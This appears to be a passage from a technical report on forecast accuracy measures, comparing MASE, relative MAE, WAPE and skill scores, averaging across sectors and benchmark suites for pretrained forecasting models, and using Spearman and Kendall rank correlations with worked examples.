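He also cites work by Catt showing that deterministic processes can produce very volatile data. A standard example is the rule that each value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09. The long-run coefficient of variation is 71% and successive values are uncorrelated, so the series looks like noise. But anyone who knows the rule and the current value can calculate the next one exactly.

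## Measuring errors against a benchmark forecast

An analyst can compare a method's error with that of a simple rule on the same sector. This avoids having to estimate the best attainable error, which requires assuming a distribution or hoping that one of several models came close to the minimum. The usual rule is a naive forecast, whose error is larger in more volatile sectors.

Suppose two sectors both have a level of about 100, and a method and a naive forecast make the following errors.

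| Sector | Naive MAE | Method's MAE | Method's SMAPE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 1.8 | about 2% | 0.9 |
| Volatile | 30 | 15 | about 15% | 0.5 |

The steady sector has the better SMAPE, but the volatile one has the better relative MAE, which is the method's MAE divided by the naive forecast's. The order reverses because SMAPE measures how far off a forecast is likely to be in proportion to the sector's size, while relative MAE measures how much the method improves on repeating the last value. A planner setting spare stock by SMAPE needs about eight times as much in the volatile sector. A manager deciding where the method is worth paying for would choose the volatile sector, where it removes 15 units of error instead of 0.2.

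### What each measure divides by

Four measures are common, and they differ in the divisor and in the period it comes from.

| Measure | What is divided | Divisor | Period of the divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE (weighted absolute percentage error) | Sum of the method's absolute errors | Sum of the actuals | Test period |
| Relative MAE | Method's MAE | Benchmark's MAE | Test period |
| Skill score | Benchmark's MAE minus method's MAE | Benchmark's MAE | Test period |
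| MASE (mean absolute scaled error) | Method's MAE | MAE of a naive forecast one step ahead | Past data, before the forecast origin |

The skill score is 1 minus the relative MAE, so the method's skill is 10% in the steady sector and 50% in the volatile one. With T past observations, the divisor of MASE is

[1/(T − m)] Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋ₘ|, summed over t = m + 1 to T

where m is 1 for the ordinary naive forecast and the number of periods in a year for the seasonal one, such as 4 for quarterly data.

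The small, volatile sector from the first invented example shows how much the choice matters. Its actuals were 10, 25, 32 and 16 thousand postings, the forecast was always 20 thousand, and the MAE was 7.75 thousand. Suppose the actuals for the five quarters before the test period were 18, 24, 15, 27 and 16 thousand.

- **WAPE:** the errors sum to 31 and the actuals to 83, which gives 37.3%.
- **MASE:** the past values changed by 6, 9, 12 and 11, or 9.5 on average, so MASE is 7.75/9.5 = 0.82.
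- **Relative MAE, benchmark fixed at the origin:** the naive forecast is 16 in every quarter and misses by 6, 9, 16 and 0. Its MAE is also 7.75, so the ratio is 1.00.
- **Relative MAE, benchmark updated every quarter:** the naive forecasts are 16, 10, 25 and 32. They miss by 6, 15, 7 and 16, or 11 on average, so the ratio is 0.70.

The same four forecasts look 30% better than a naive forecast, 18% better or no better, depending on which benchmark error is used as the divisor. If the forecaster fixed all four numbers at the start, the fair ratio is 1.00 (no better), because only that ratio uses a benchmark based on the same information the forecaster had.

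WAPE is the weighted MAPE from the comparison of the two invented sectors. It uses no benchmark and, like SMAPE, measures the error relative to the level. Its divisor doesn't depend on the forecast, so the median is the best forecast under WAPE, as it is under MAE. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, point out that dividing by the mean of the actuals makes sense only if that mean is stable. In a sector that grows from 50 to 150, the mean of 100 is far from the level at both the start and the end.

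Hyndman and Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They took the divisor from past data because relative MAE needs several forecasts for the same series, and an evaluator may have only one at each horizon. The ratio of a single error to the benchmark's error has an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the benchmark's error can be almost zero. In one series from the M3 competition, successive values were identical, so some of these ratios were 0/0. MASE's divisor is zero only if all past values in the series are identical.

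A MASE of 2 means that the errors were about twice as large as those of a one-step naive forecast on past data. The method may still have been more accurate than a naive forecast over the test period, because errors grow with the horizon. In a sector that moves by independent random steps, for example, a naive forecast fixed at the origin has an expected MASE of about 2.04 over a test period of eight quarters, so a method with a MASE of 1.5 beats it comfortably.

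Some recent papers do not make this distinction clear. *Zeus* (2026), which presents a pretrained forecasting model, defines MASE as the model's MAE divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, without stating the time period over which either is calculated. A reader who applies the formula as written would compute a relative MAE.

### What a ratio of 1 means

A relative MAE of 1 can be the best achievable result. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that when a series is a random walk, no method can beat the naive forecast except by chance. They add that stock prices, wind power and wind speed are close to random walks, and that improvements over the naive forecast on such series are often only a few per cent.

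Other series allow larger improvements on the naive forecast. Suppose a sector's values fluctuate around a fixed mean with variance s², and φ is the correlation between one value and the next. If each value depends on the past only through the one before it, the one-step naive forecast has an error variance of 2(1 − φ)s². The best possible forecast uses φ to move part of the way back to the mean, and its error variance is (1 − φ²)s². The ratio of the best forecast's error variance to the naive forecast's is (1 + φ)/2, so for normally distributed errors the lowest attainable relative MAE is √[(1 + φ)/2].

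| Correlation between successive values | Lowest attainable relative MAE |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Approaching 1 | 1.00 |

The ratios in the opening example, 0.9 and 0.5, could therefore both be the best attainable. This would require a correlation between successive quarters of about 0.6 in the steady sector and −0.5 in the volatile one, where a low quarter would usually follow a high one. Relative MAE adjusts for the size of a sector's movements, but a ranking of sectors by relative MAE still partly reflects how easy the naive forecast is to beat in each.

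### How the benchmark can mislead

MASE compares errors in the test period with movements in an earlier period, so a change in volatility between the two distorts it. The test period is more volatile than the earlier one in the first sector below and less volatile in the second.

| Sector | Naive MAE, past | Naive MAE, test | Method's MAE, test | MASE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm past, rough test | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
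| Rough past, calm test | 30 | 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The second sector has a much better MASE, although its forecast errors were twice as large as those from repeating the last value. Hotel employment before and during the pandemic would resemble the first case. Relative MAE avoids the problem because both errors come from the same period, but its divisor then depends on only a few test values.

Changes in difficulty over time also distort comparisons between forecasters who were active at different times. Bland (2026), in *Assessing forecast accuracy in the face of varying forecast difficulty*, studied 7,258 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US unemployment made by 151 professional forecasters since 1968. In his statistical model, the noise in a forecast is the forecaster's imprecision multiplied by the difficulty of the quarter, which is the same for everyone. Estimated difficulty was generally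 higher in recessions and highest during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The model's adjusted ranking of the forecasters had no visible relationship with a ranking by raw error. Bland concludes that raw errors may be poor measures of accuracy. That is plausible, but the adjusted ranking is also very uncertain, since its top forecaster had only a 21% probability of being the best. Two rankings that are largely noise would look unrelated anyway.

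A naive error close to zero can make the relative MAE very large even when the forecast is good. If a sector has a level of 100, a naive MAE of 0.01 and a method's MAE of 0.05, the relative MAE is 5, even though both forecasts are nearly exact. If the method halves the naive error in nine other sectors, the mean relative MAE over all ten is 0.95, an apparent improvement of only 5%. Davydenko and Fildes note that small divisors are most likely in short series, and that removing the extreme ratios before taking the mean biases the result.

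A weak benchmark can make a poor method look good. The sector from the previous section has about 50,000 postings in three quarters of the year and 250,000 in the fourth. The ordinary naive forecast misses by about 200,000 twice a year, so its MAE is about 100,000. The seasonal naive forecast has an MAE of about 5,600. A method with an MAE of 8,000 therefore has a relative MAE of 0.08 against the first benchmark and 1.4 against the second. Hewamalage and colleagues say they regularly see papers at leading machine-learning venues make this mistake by comparing long-term forecasts of seasonal series only with non-seasonal models.

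The gap between the two benchmarks varies a lot between sectors. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tested both on a large collection of series, using a ranked probability score. The ordinary naive forecast's error was 2.29 times the seasonal one's in transport, but 0.94 times in sales, where the seasonal forecast was slightly worse. A table that uses the same benchmark for every sector can therefore set a harder test in one sector than in another. It is safer to compute both benchmarks and use the one that did better on past data.

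### Averaging over sectors

Suppose a method halves the naive error in one sector and doubles it in another. Its relative errors of 0.5 and 2 have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so it seems 25% worse than the naive forecast. If the analyst makes the method the benchmark instead, the naive forecast's relative errors are 2 and 0.5, and it too seems 25% worse. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1 whichever forecast is the benchmark.

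Skill scores have the same problem. The two sectors' scores of 50% and −100% average −25%. This happens because an improvement can lower a ratio by at most 1, while a deterioration can raise it without limit.

Davydenko and Fildes show that this affects MASE too. When a MASE covers several series, it equals the arithmetic mean of each series' MAE divided by its past naive MAE, weighted by the number of forecasts. They conclude that it overrates the benchmark. They recommend the average relative MAE instead:

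AvgRelMAE = exp[Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ]

Here rᵢ is the relative MAE of series i on the test data and nᵢ is its number of forecasts. With logarithms, halving and doubling the relative MAE have equal and opposite effects, so the ranking of two methods does not depend on the choice of benchmark.

Their data come from a maker of consumer goods and cover 412 product series, with 6,882 monthly observations. Each observation includes the forecast from the company's software, the final forecast after experts adjusted it, and the actual sales, so they could test whether the adjustments improved accuracy.

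| Measure | Raised forecasts: before → after | Lowered forecasts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% |
| Median percentage error | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |

When the experts lowered forecasts, accuracy improved on all four measures. When they raised forecasts, MAPE rose by more than half, MASE did not change, and AvgRelMAE improved by 4%, which was significant at the 5% level. Across all adjustments, AvgRelMAE improved by 10%.

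The table shows that the choice of average can change the conclusion, but it does not show that the geometric mean gives the right one. If a few raised forecasts went badly wrong and left the company with unsold stock, the cost could exceed the gains from many small improvements. The geometric mean gives such failures less weight, so it is suitable for measuring how a method typically changes the error in a sector, but not for measuring the total cost of the errors.

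The two sectors from the opening example have relative MAEs of 0.9 and 0.5, with an arithmetic mean of 0.70 and a geometric mean of 0.67. Summing the errors across the sectors first gives 16.8 for the method and 32 for the naive forecast, a ratio of 0.53, because almost all the error is in the volatile sector. An analyst who cares about total error should report the 0.53.

The geometric mean should also be taken across series, after computing the MAE for each one, rather than over single errors. Davydenko and Fildes compare two methods whose errors have the same variance, one with normally distributed errors and the other with fatter tails. The geometric mean of single relative errors is 0.69 in favour of the fat-tailed method, although the two are equally good under squared error. The ratio of their MAEs is about 0.80. Geometric averaging of single errors favours a method that is often almost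 exactly right and gives little weight to its occasional very large errors.

### How current test suites score forecasting models

Developers of pretrained forecasting models now compare them on suites that cover many fields. These suites have the same problem as a table of sectors, on a much larger scale. GIFT-Eval contains about 144,000 series from 23 datasets, in 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. Aksu and colleagues originally scored models on it using MAPE and the ranked probability score, each divided by the seasonal naive forecast's result.

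MASE has since replaced MAPE. *t0* (2026), which tests a new model on the suite, describes the current procedure. The evaluator divides each series' MAE by the seasonal naive error on its past data, then divides the model's result for each of the 97 combinations by the seasonal naive forecast's result for the same combination. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so the seasonal naive forecast scores exactly 1. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a version for language models that can use written context, does the same with 78 groups and specifies an arithmetic mean within each group.

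Dividing twice is sensible because the first division stops large series from dominating a group, and the second corrects for long horizons and for test periods that were more volatile than the past. But the second correction applies to the whole group, so one series that suddenly became volatile can still determine the group's result. Suppose that in nine of a group's ten series, the naive forecast has a MASE of 1 and the model 0.8. In the tenth, the test period is ten times as volatile as the past, and the naive forecast has a MASE of 10 and the model 12. The group means are 1.90 and 1.92, so the model's ratio is 1.01, although its errors were 20% smaller in nine of the ten series. The geometric mean of the ten separate ratios would be 0.83.

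In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compute a similar score over 100 forecasting tasks. They divide each model's MASE on a task by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast, limit the ratio to between 0.01 and 100, take the geometric mean across tasks and subtract it from 1 to get a skill score. Without the limits, a single perfect forecast would make the geometric mean zero. They checked that none of the tasks had a seasonal naive error near zero. If a model crashes on a task, it receives the seasonal naive forecast's score, which is generous to models that fail often.

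They also report the average win rate, the share of comparisons with other models, over all tasks, in which a model had the lower error. Ties count as half a win. This addresses Davydenko and Fildes's point that a share of wins is hard to interpret when two methods often make identical forecasts, but not their objection that it ignores the size of the differences.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
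|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| Combination of statistical methods | 47.7% | 16.4% |
| TFT (neural network trained on each task) | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0% |

The statistical combination won slightly more comparisons than TFT, but TFT reduced the error by more on average. Even the seasonal naive forecast won a fifth of its comparisons. To see which differences were reliable, Shchur and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 tasks, with repetition, and recalculated the scores for pairs of models each time. When the test scored predicted distributions, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead, but the order of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could change with a different set of tasks.

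Skill scores from different suites are comparable only if the suites use the same benchmark forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a suite for forecasts that account for interventions, also uses a geometric mean, but its benchmark repeats the last observed value instead of the last season. On strongly seasonal data, the same forecasts would get a much higher skill score against that benchmark.

Average errors also depend on how the results are weighted. GIFT-Eval gives every combination equal weight, however many series it contains. Economic and financial series make up 69% of the collection but come from only 6 of its 55 datasets, by Shchur and colleagues' count. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) also uses equal weights for GIFT-Eval, but for four older collections it weights MASE by the number of series, so the M4 competition, with 100,000 series, largely determines the result.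 Equal weights suit a question about sectors in general, while weighting by size suits a question about the typical series. In fev-bench, giving every field the same total weight left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

### Grouping by size and volatility

An average over sectors doesn't show where a method works. Grouping the sectors by characteristics known in advance is a simple way to find out. *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers* (Kim, McCarthy and Lee, 2026) groups companies this way. It forecasts the weekly sales of 966 US companies in 25 industries, using card transactions from about 2.3 million people. Its model, CBMT, is a neural network that jointly predicts new customers, repeat orders and spending per order, and combines them into sales. The model was trained on data up to March 2019 and then forecast the 47 weeks to February 2020 without using any actual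 data from those weeks.

Mean SMAPE for total sales was 15.5% for CBMT and 22.1% for the best established customer-base model. CBMT had the lowest mean SMAPE of the three models compared in 24 of the 25 industries, all except charitable giving. A similar network that predicts total sales directly had a mean SMAPE of 15.9%, and its difference from CBMT was not statistically significant. The direct network's median SMAPE was lower than CBMT's, at 9.6% against 10.5%, so CBMT's small advantage on the mean comes from avoiding some very large errors.

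Kim and colleagues also report MASE and say that it does not change their main conclusions. This holds for total sales, where mean MASE was 1.28 for CBMT and 2.12 for the established model. But for the weekly sales of separate customer groups, CBMT had a lower median SMAPE than a random forest, a standard machine-learning method (47.6% against 51.9%), and a higher median MASE (0.45 against 0.41).

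Their MASE is also closer to a relative MAE. As written, the formula divides by the average weekly change over the same weeks as the errors. This is the error of a naive forecast that uses the previous week's actual sales, which nobody forecasting in March 2019 had. CBMT's median of 0.95 for total sales is therefore better than it looks, and its mean of 1.28 does not show that it was worse than a naive forecast made at the same time.

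To find out where forecasting is hard, Kim and colleagues predicted CBMT's error for each company from 21 characteristics of its past data. The two most influential were the total number of orders and the coefficient of variation of weekly sales. They then split the companies into three equal groups by predicted error and counted how often CBMT had the lowest SMAPE of four models. The 95% Wilson intervals in the table were calculated for this report from those counts.

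| Predicted difficulty | CBMT's SMAPE | SMAPE of LSTM, another neural network | SMAPE of the best established model | Companies where CBMT was best | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.8% | 37.2% | 39.9% | 293 of 322 (91%) | 87–94% |
| Medium | 49.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 251 of 322 (78%) | 73–82% |
| High | 83.5% | 89.6% | 94.9% | 190 of 322 (59%) | 54–64% |

These figures are for the sales of separate customer groups, which explains why they are so much higher than those for total sales. A Wilson interval for a win rate p among n companies, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, is

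[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Unlike the simpler interval p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), it never goes below 0% or above 100%, and it works better for small groups.

The intervals do not overlap, so the fall in the win rate is not due to sampling error. Kim and colleagues also say that CBMT's advantage narrows as difficulty rises, citing a SMAPE 22% lower than LSTM's in the easy group but only 7% lower in the hard one. Much of this narrowing comes from dividing by LSTM's SMAPE, which is higher in the hard group. In percentage points, CBMT's lead over LSTM shrank only from 8.3 to 6.1, and its lead over the established model grew slightly from 11.0 to 11.4. SMAPE's ceiling of 200% may also compress the differences in the hard group. The study does not report a naive forecast's error for the three groups, so readers cannot tell how much of the hard group's high SMAPE was avoidable.

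Predicted difficulty depends on both size and volatility, so Kim and colleagues also sorted the companies into a three-by-three grid by total orders and variation in sales. CBMT won most often in every cell and did best where volatility was low. However, each cell would hold about 107 companies if size and volatility were unrelated, but the cell for large, volatile companies has only 24. A 50% win rate in that cell would have an interval of 31–69%, compared with 41–59% in a cell of 107.

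The grid is still worth the loss of precision. Large companies are rarely volatile, so a table by size alone would partly show the effect of volatility, and a table by volatility alone would partly show the effect of size. A set of only 25 or 55 sectors is too small to fill nine cells. Two or three volatility groups would work better, with each sector's relative MAE printed beside its SMAPE.

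## Rank correlation: calculation, uncertainty and uses

An analyst with too few sectors to split into groups can instead rank them all by volatility and by forecast error, then measure how well the two rankings agree. A rank correlation expresses this agreement as one number, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Forecasters also use it to compare the predicted order of sectors with the actual one, to compare two error measures, and to check whether an order persists over time.

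### Two coefficients on five sectors

To calculate Spearman's ρ, the analyst replaces each value with its rank and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Sectors with equal values each get the average of the ranks they would occupy. In the invented example below, retail and construction tie for third and fourth place on volatility, so each gets a rank of 3.5.

| Sector | Log-volatility | SMAPE | Volatility rank | SMAPE rank | Difference |
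|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.03 | 6% | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Education | 0.05 | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Retail | 0.08 | 9% | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Construction | 0.08 | 12% | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Mining | 0.20 | 18% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For n sectors without ties, there is a shortcut that uses only the rank differences d:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here the squared differences sum to 2.5, so the shortcut gives 0.875. The tie makes this slightly wrong. The correlation of the ranks themselves is 8.5/√(9.5 × 10) = 0.872. The error is small with one tie but can be large if many sectors share a value.

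Kendall's τ compares the sectors in pairs, and five sectors form ten pairs. The more volatile sector has the higher SMAPE in eight of them and the lower SMAPE in one (health care and education). The remaining pair is tied and counts for neither. The simplest version, τ-a, is (8 − 1)/10 = 0.70. Statistical software usually reports τ-b, which corrects for ties by dividing by √(9 × 10) instead of 10 and gives 0.74.

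τ is the easier of the two to interpret. Without ties, a τ of 0.70 means that 85% of pairs are in the same order on both lists. ρ squares the rank differences, so it punishes one badly misplaced sector more. If the sector ranked first on one list comes last on the other and everyone else moves up one place, τ is 0.2 but ρ is 0.

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ are on different scales, and τ is usually closer to zero. For normally distributed data, τ is 2/π times the arcsine of the Pearson correlation (Bonett and Wright, 2000, *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*). A Pearson correlation of 0.7 then corresponds to a τ of 0.49 and a ρ of 0.68, so a reader who compares one study's τ with another's ρ will think the first relationship is weaker even when the two are equally strong.

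### What ranks leave out

Suppose five sectors actually have 3, 5, 8, 12 and 40 thousand postings, and the forecasts are 30, 50, 80, 120 and 400 thousand. Every forecast is ten times too large, which gives a SMAPE of 164%, but the forecasts rank the sectors correctly, so ρ and τ are both 1. Multiplying the forecasts by any positive number, taking their logarithms or squaring them would leave ρ at 1, because none of these changes the order.

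Forecasts can also have a low SMAPE but rank the sectors wrongly. If five sectors end at index levels of 102.0, 102.1, 102.2, 102.3 and 102.4 and the forecasts are the same numbers in reverse order, SMAPE is only 0.23% but ρ is −1. These forecasts would be useless for picking the fastest-growing sector, while the first forecaster's would be useless for planning staff numbers.

### How much a few sectors can show

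Two unrelated lists can agree by chance, and with few sectors they often do. A permutation test measures how often. The analyst keeps one list fixed and puts the other in every possible order. The p-value is the share of those orders that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

Lane, in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, uses an example of five pairs of values whose two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, which gives a ρ of 0.90. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, one gives a ρ of 1 and four give 0.90, so the one-sided p-value is 5/120, or 4.2%. The one-sided test suits an analyst who was interested only in a positive correlation from the start. If a negative correlation would also have counted as a finding, the five mirror-image orders count too, and the p-value is 8.3%, above the usual 5% limit. With five pairs, only identical or exactly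 reversed rankings give a two-sided p-value below 5% (2/120, or 1.7%).

The same method works with ties, where printed tables do not strictly apply. In the example with retail and construction, 8 of the 120 orders give an absolute ρ of at least 0.872, so the p-value is 6.7%. A computer can list all 3,628,800 orders of ten sectors, and for longer lists a random sample of 10,000 orders is enough.

The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists the smallest significant correlations. Its columns are for one-sided tests, so the two-sided 5% level is in the column headed 0.025. A reader who uses the 0.05 column by mistake gets 0.564 for ten sectors instead of 0.648.

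A confidence interval is more informative than a test because it gives the range of correlations compatible with the data. Bonett and Wright's interval first converts ρ to z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], which has a more nearly normal distribution. The 95% limits are

z ± 1.96·√[(1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)]

and the analyst converts each limit L back with (e^(2L) − 1)/(e^(2L) + 1). The table shows the interval for an observed ρ of 0.65. The threshold for 55 sectors comes from the usual t approximation, and the others from the York table.

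| Number of sectors | Smallest significant ρ, positive or negative (two-sided 5%) | Approximate 95% interval around 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.64 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.04 to 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.88 |
| 55 | 0.27 | 0.44 to 0.79 |

With ten sectors, as in the study of ten US industries, a correlation of 0.65 is just significant, yet its confidence interval just includes zero. The test and the interval disagree because they use different approximations, and the data are not enough to settle such a close case. Bonett and Wright checked their interval formula by simulation with samples of 20 to 200, and the intervals contained the true value in 94.0% to 95.8% of samples. These simulations do not show that the formula works with five or ten sectors. Bonett and Wright also calculate that an interval 0.3 wide requires 60 sectors when the true ρ is 0.7.

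These calculations treat the sectors as independent, but sectors rarely are. *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection* (Ammon and Heinz, 2026) groups S&P 500 stocks into five industries. The volatility of all five rose and fell together from the early 1980s to 2025, with shared peaks around 2000–2002, 2008–2009 and 2020–2021. After Ammon and Heinz removed three common components, the correlation between firms in different industries was close to zero, but some remained between firms in the same industry.

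A shock that raises every sector's error by the same proportion does not change the rank correlation, because the sectors stay in the same order. Shocks that hit only some sectors are a problem. A pandemic, for example, causes large forecast errors for hotels, restaurants and airlines at the same time, and the three are probably also similar in the variable being compared with the errors, so together they are closer to one observation than to three.

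If ten sectors consist of five pairs, and the two members of a pair always share the same rank on both lists, only the order of the pairs can vary, so there are 120 possible orders instead of 3.6 million. A ρ of 0.70 has a p-value between 2% and 5% for ten independent sectors, but 28/120, or 23%, for the five pairs. Real sectors fall in between, so the York threshold for ten sectors is too lenient.

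### Predicted order against actual order

The most direct use of ρ is to check whether the forecasts put the sectors in the right order, but the result depends on which quantity the analyst ranks. The BLS projections of 2024 employment in mining, federal government, wholesale trade, transportation and health care wrongly put wholesale trade above transportation but otherwise ordered the sectors correctly, so ρ is 0.90. But health care has 38 times as many jobs as mining, and anyone who knows roughly how large the sectors are would do about as well. Ranking growth rates instead avoids rewarding forecasts for reflecting these differences in size.

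Ammon and Heinz forecast next month's volatility for about 445 stocks at a time and use the forecasts to build the portfolio with the lowest risk. A proportional error common to all stocks, such as every forecast being twice as high as it should be, doesn't change which portfolio is best. They therefore split the squared error of the log forecasts into a scale error, which is the part common to all stocks in a month, and a dispersion error, which is the rest. They also calculate ρ between forecast and actual volatility in each of 421 months to measure how well the forecasts order the stocks.

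| Forecasting method | Mean ρ | Scale error | Dispersion error | Yearly volatility of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the past ten years | 0.556 | 0.655 | 0.482 | 11.44% |
| Factor model, a few common influences on all stocks | 0.687 | 0.154 | 0.347 | 10.09% |
| Time-series model with the same coefficients for all stocks | 0.697 | 0.161 | 0.335 | 9.13% |

The factor model had the smaller scale error, but the model with shared coefficients had the smaller dispersion error and produced the safer portfolio. Ammon and Heinz offer this as a plausible explanation for its success. The table also shows how little ρ can reveal about practical value. The two models differ by only 0.01 in ρ, while the portfolio's volatility differs by almost a tenth. (The first row is less comparable, because that method also estimates the correlations between stocks differently.)

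### Accuracy against a measure of difficulty

If a feature of a sector's past data reliably goes with large forecast errors, a forecaster can use it as a warning before making any forecast. Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, looked for such features in data from the German electricity transmission grid. Their 2,807 weekly series come from 66 measurement sites and record disturbances such as voltage distortion, harmonics (unwanted currents and voltages at multiples of the grid's frequency) and flicker. Eight models each used 105 weeks of every series to forecast the next 36.

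The benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, with a season of one year. Holt-Winters, SARIMA and Prophet are established models for seasonal data. The other four separate the seasonal pattern with a procedure called STL, repeat that pattern, and forecast the remainder with a simpler method.

| Model | Mean SMAPE | Mean rank (1 is best) | Share of series where it beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
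| STL with ARIMA | 17.63% | 3.40 | 72.3% |
| STL with exponential smoothing | 18.44% | 3.59 | 65.9% |
| Seasonal naive (benchmark) | 18.83% | 4.93 | – |
| SARIMA | 18.87% | 4.27 | 57.9% |
| Prophet | 19.19% | 4.13 | 57.4% |
| STL with Holt's method | 20.37% | 4.51 | 55.0% |
| STL with drift | 22.77% | 5.29 | 46.0% |
| Holt-Winters | 23.89% | 5.88 | 37.8% |

The benchmark is third by mean SMAPE but sixth of eight by mean rank. (The article's text puts it below six of the seven other models, but its table shows five.) The rankings differ because mean rank depends only on how often a model does better than the others, while mean SMAPE also depends on by how much. Prophet beat the benchmark on 57.4% of the series but still had a higher mean SMAPE, so its average loss to the benchmark must have been at least 1.35 times as large as its average win. The benchmark is seldom the best model, but it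 avoids very large errors, and only STL with ARIMA had a lower 95th-percentile SMAPE.

A model's mean rank also depends on which other models are in the comparison, as *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* warns. The benchmark's mean rank is 1 plus the sum of the seven shares in the last column, or 4.92, which matches the table apart from rounding. Adding a ninth model that beats the benchmark on 70% of the series would raise that mean rank to 5.6, even though the benchmark's forecasts would not change.

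To find warning signs, Feistel and colleagues calculated features of the 105 past weeks and correlated each with forecast accuracy. Two features stood out, SVD entropy and the crest factor. SVD entropy is calculated by sliding a three-week window along the series, stacking the triples into a matrix, and measuring how evenly the matrix's content is spread over three independent patterns. It is close to 0 if one pattern accounts for almost everything and 1 if all three matter equally. The crest factor is the largest value divided by the root mean square of all values, so it is high for series with spikes.

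Spearman's ρ between SVD entropy and SMAPE was at least 0.76, and for the crest factor it was at least 0.68. Both features correlated similarly with MAPE but only weakly with MASE, which divides by the past error of a naive forecast. This pattern held for all eight models. Feistel and colleagues say the features capture intrinsic properties of the series.

SVD entropy seems to be mostly a measure of volatility relative to the level of the series, and SMAPE is high when that volatility is high. This would explain why SVD entropy correlates with SMAPE but only weakly with MASE. If a large constant is added to every value and every forecast, SVD entropy and SMAPE both fall towards 0, and the crest factor falls towards 1. This assumes that the data are not standardised first. Feistel and colleagues standardise the data for some of their other features but mention no such step for SVD entropy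 or the crest factor. MASE does not change, because the constant cancels out of the errors and out of the past changes used to scale them. RMSE divided by the range of the data is also unaffected by a constant, and its correlations were weak too. SVD entropy can therefore warn a grid operator of large percentage errors, but it does little to identify the series where a model improves on a naive forecast.

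Feistel and colleagues also fitted a formula for the probability of a poor forecast, which they define as a SMAPE above 25%. The probability is above 60% if SVD entropy exceeds 0.2 and the crest factor exceeds 2, and above 80% if SVD entropy exceeds 0.3. They estimated these thresholds on the same 2,807 series, so new data would probably give somewhat worse results. One series had an SVD entropy of only 0.09 but a SMAPE of 101%, because its behaviour changed abruptly after the forecast origin, which no feature of past data could have predicted.

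The correlations were calculated separately for each model, because pooling the forecasts of eight models would count each series eight times. But the series are not independent either. Each site contributes about 43, and at five sites 20% to 30% of the series had poor forecasts from every model. Treating all 2,807 series as independent gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.78 around a ρ of 0.76. Using the number of sites, 66, as the sample size gives a wider interval of 0.61 to 0.86, still clearly above zero.

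### Agreement between error measures and stability of the order

Armstrong and Collopy used ρ for both purposes, though they ranked forecasting methods instead of sectors. To test stability, they divided their series into five subsamples of about 20, ranked 11 methods on annual data and 13 on quarterly data in each subsample, and averaged the correlations between the five rankings. They also built a consensus ranking from all six error measures and correlated each measure's ranking with it.

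| Error measure | Average ρ between subsamples | Average ρ with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Median percentage error | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Median of relative errors | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Share of series where the method beats a naive forecast | 0.70 | 0.69 |

RMSE gave nearly unrelated rankings from one subsample to the next, and for forecasts eight quarters ahead the average correlation was −0.13. The share of series won was the most stable measure but agreed poorly with the others because it ignores the size of the errors, so stability alone does not make a ranking valid. The consensus is not a neutral benchmark, since all six measures contribute to it and three of them are relative to a naive forecast.

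Two accuracy measures can rank forecasting methods similarly by chance, and noise in a small sample can make their rankings differ. With 11 methods, the York threshold for rank correlation is 0.618. Only 4 of the 15 pairs of measures reached it on 18 annual series, but 9 did on 90 series. The correlation between RMSE and the median relative error rose from −0.31 on the smaller set to 0.79 on the larger one. Armstrong and Collopy conclude that the measures largely assess the same thing. The threshold is only a rough guide, because two of the 11 methods are combinations of the others.

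They also estimate that MAPE needs 49 series and RMSE needs 170 to be as reliable as the share of series won is with 18. These estimates are wrong because they use the number of series in a significance formula that requires the number of ranked items, which was 11. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard rule for how reliability grows with the amount of data, gives about 85 series for MAPE and 230 for RMSE.

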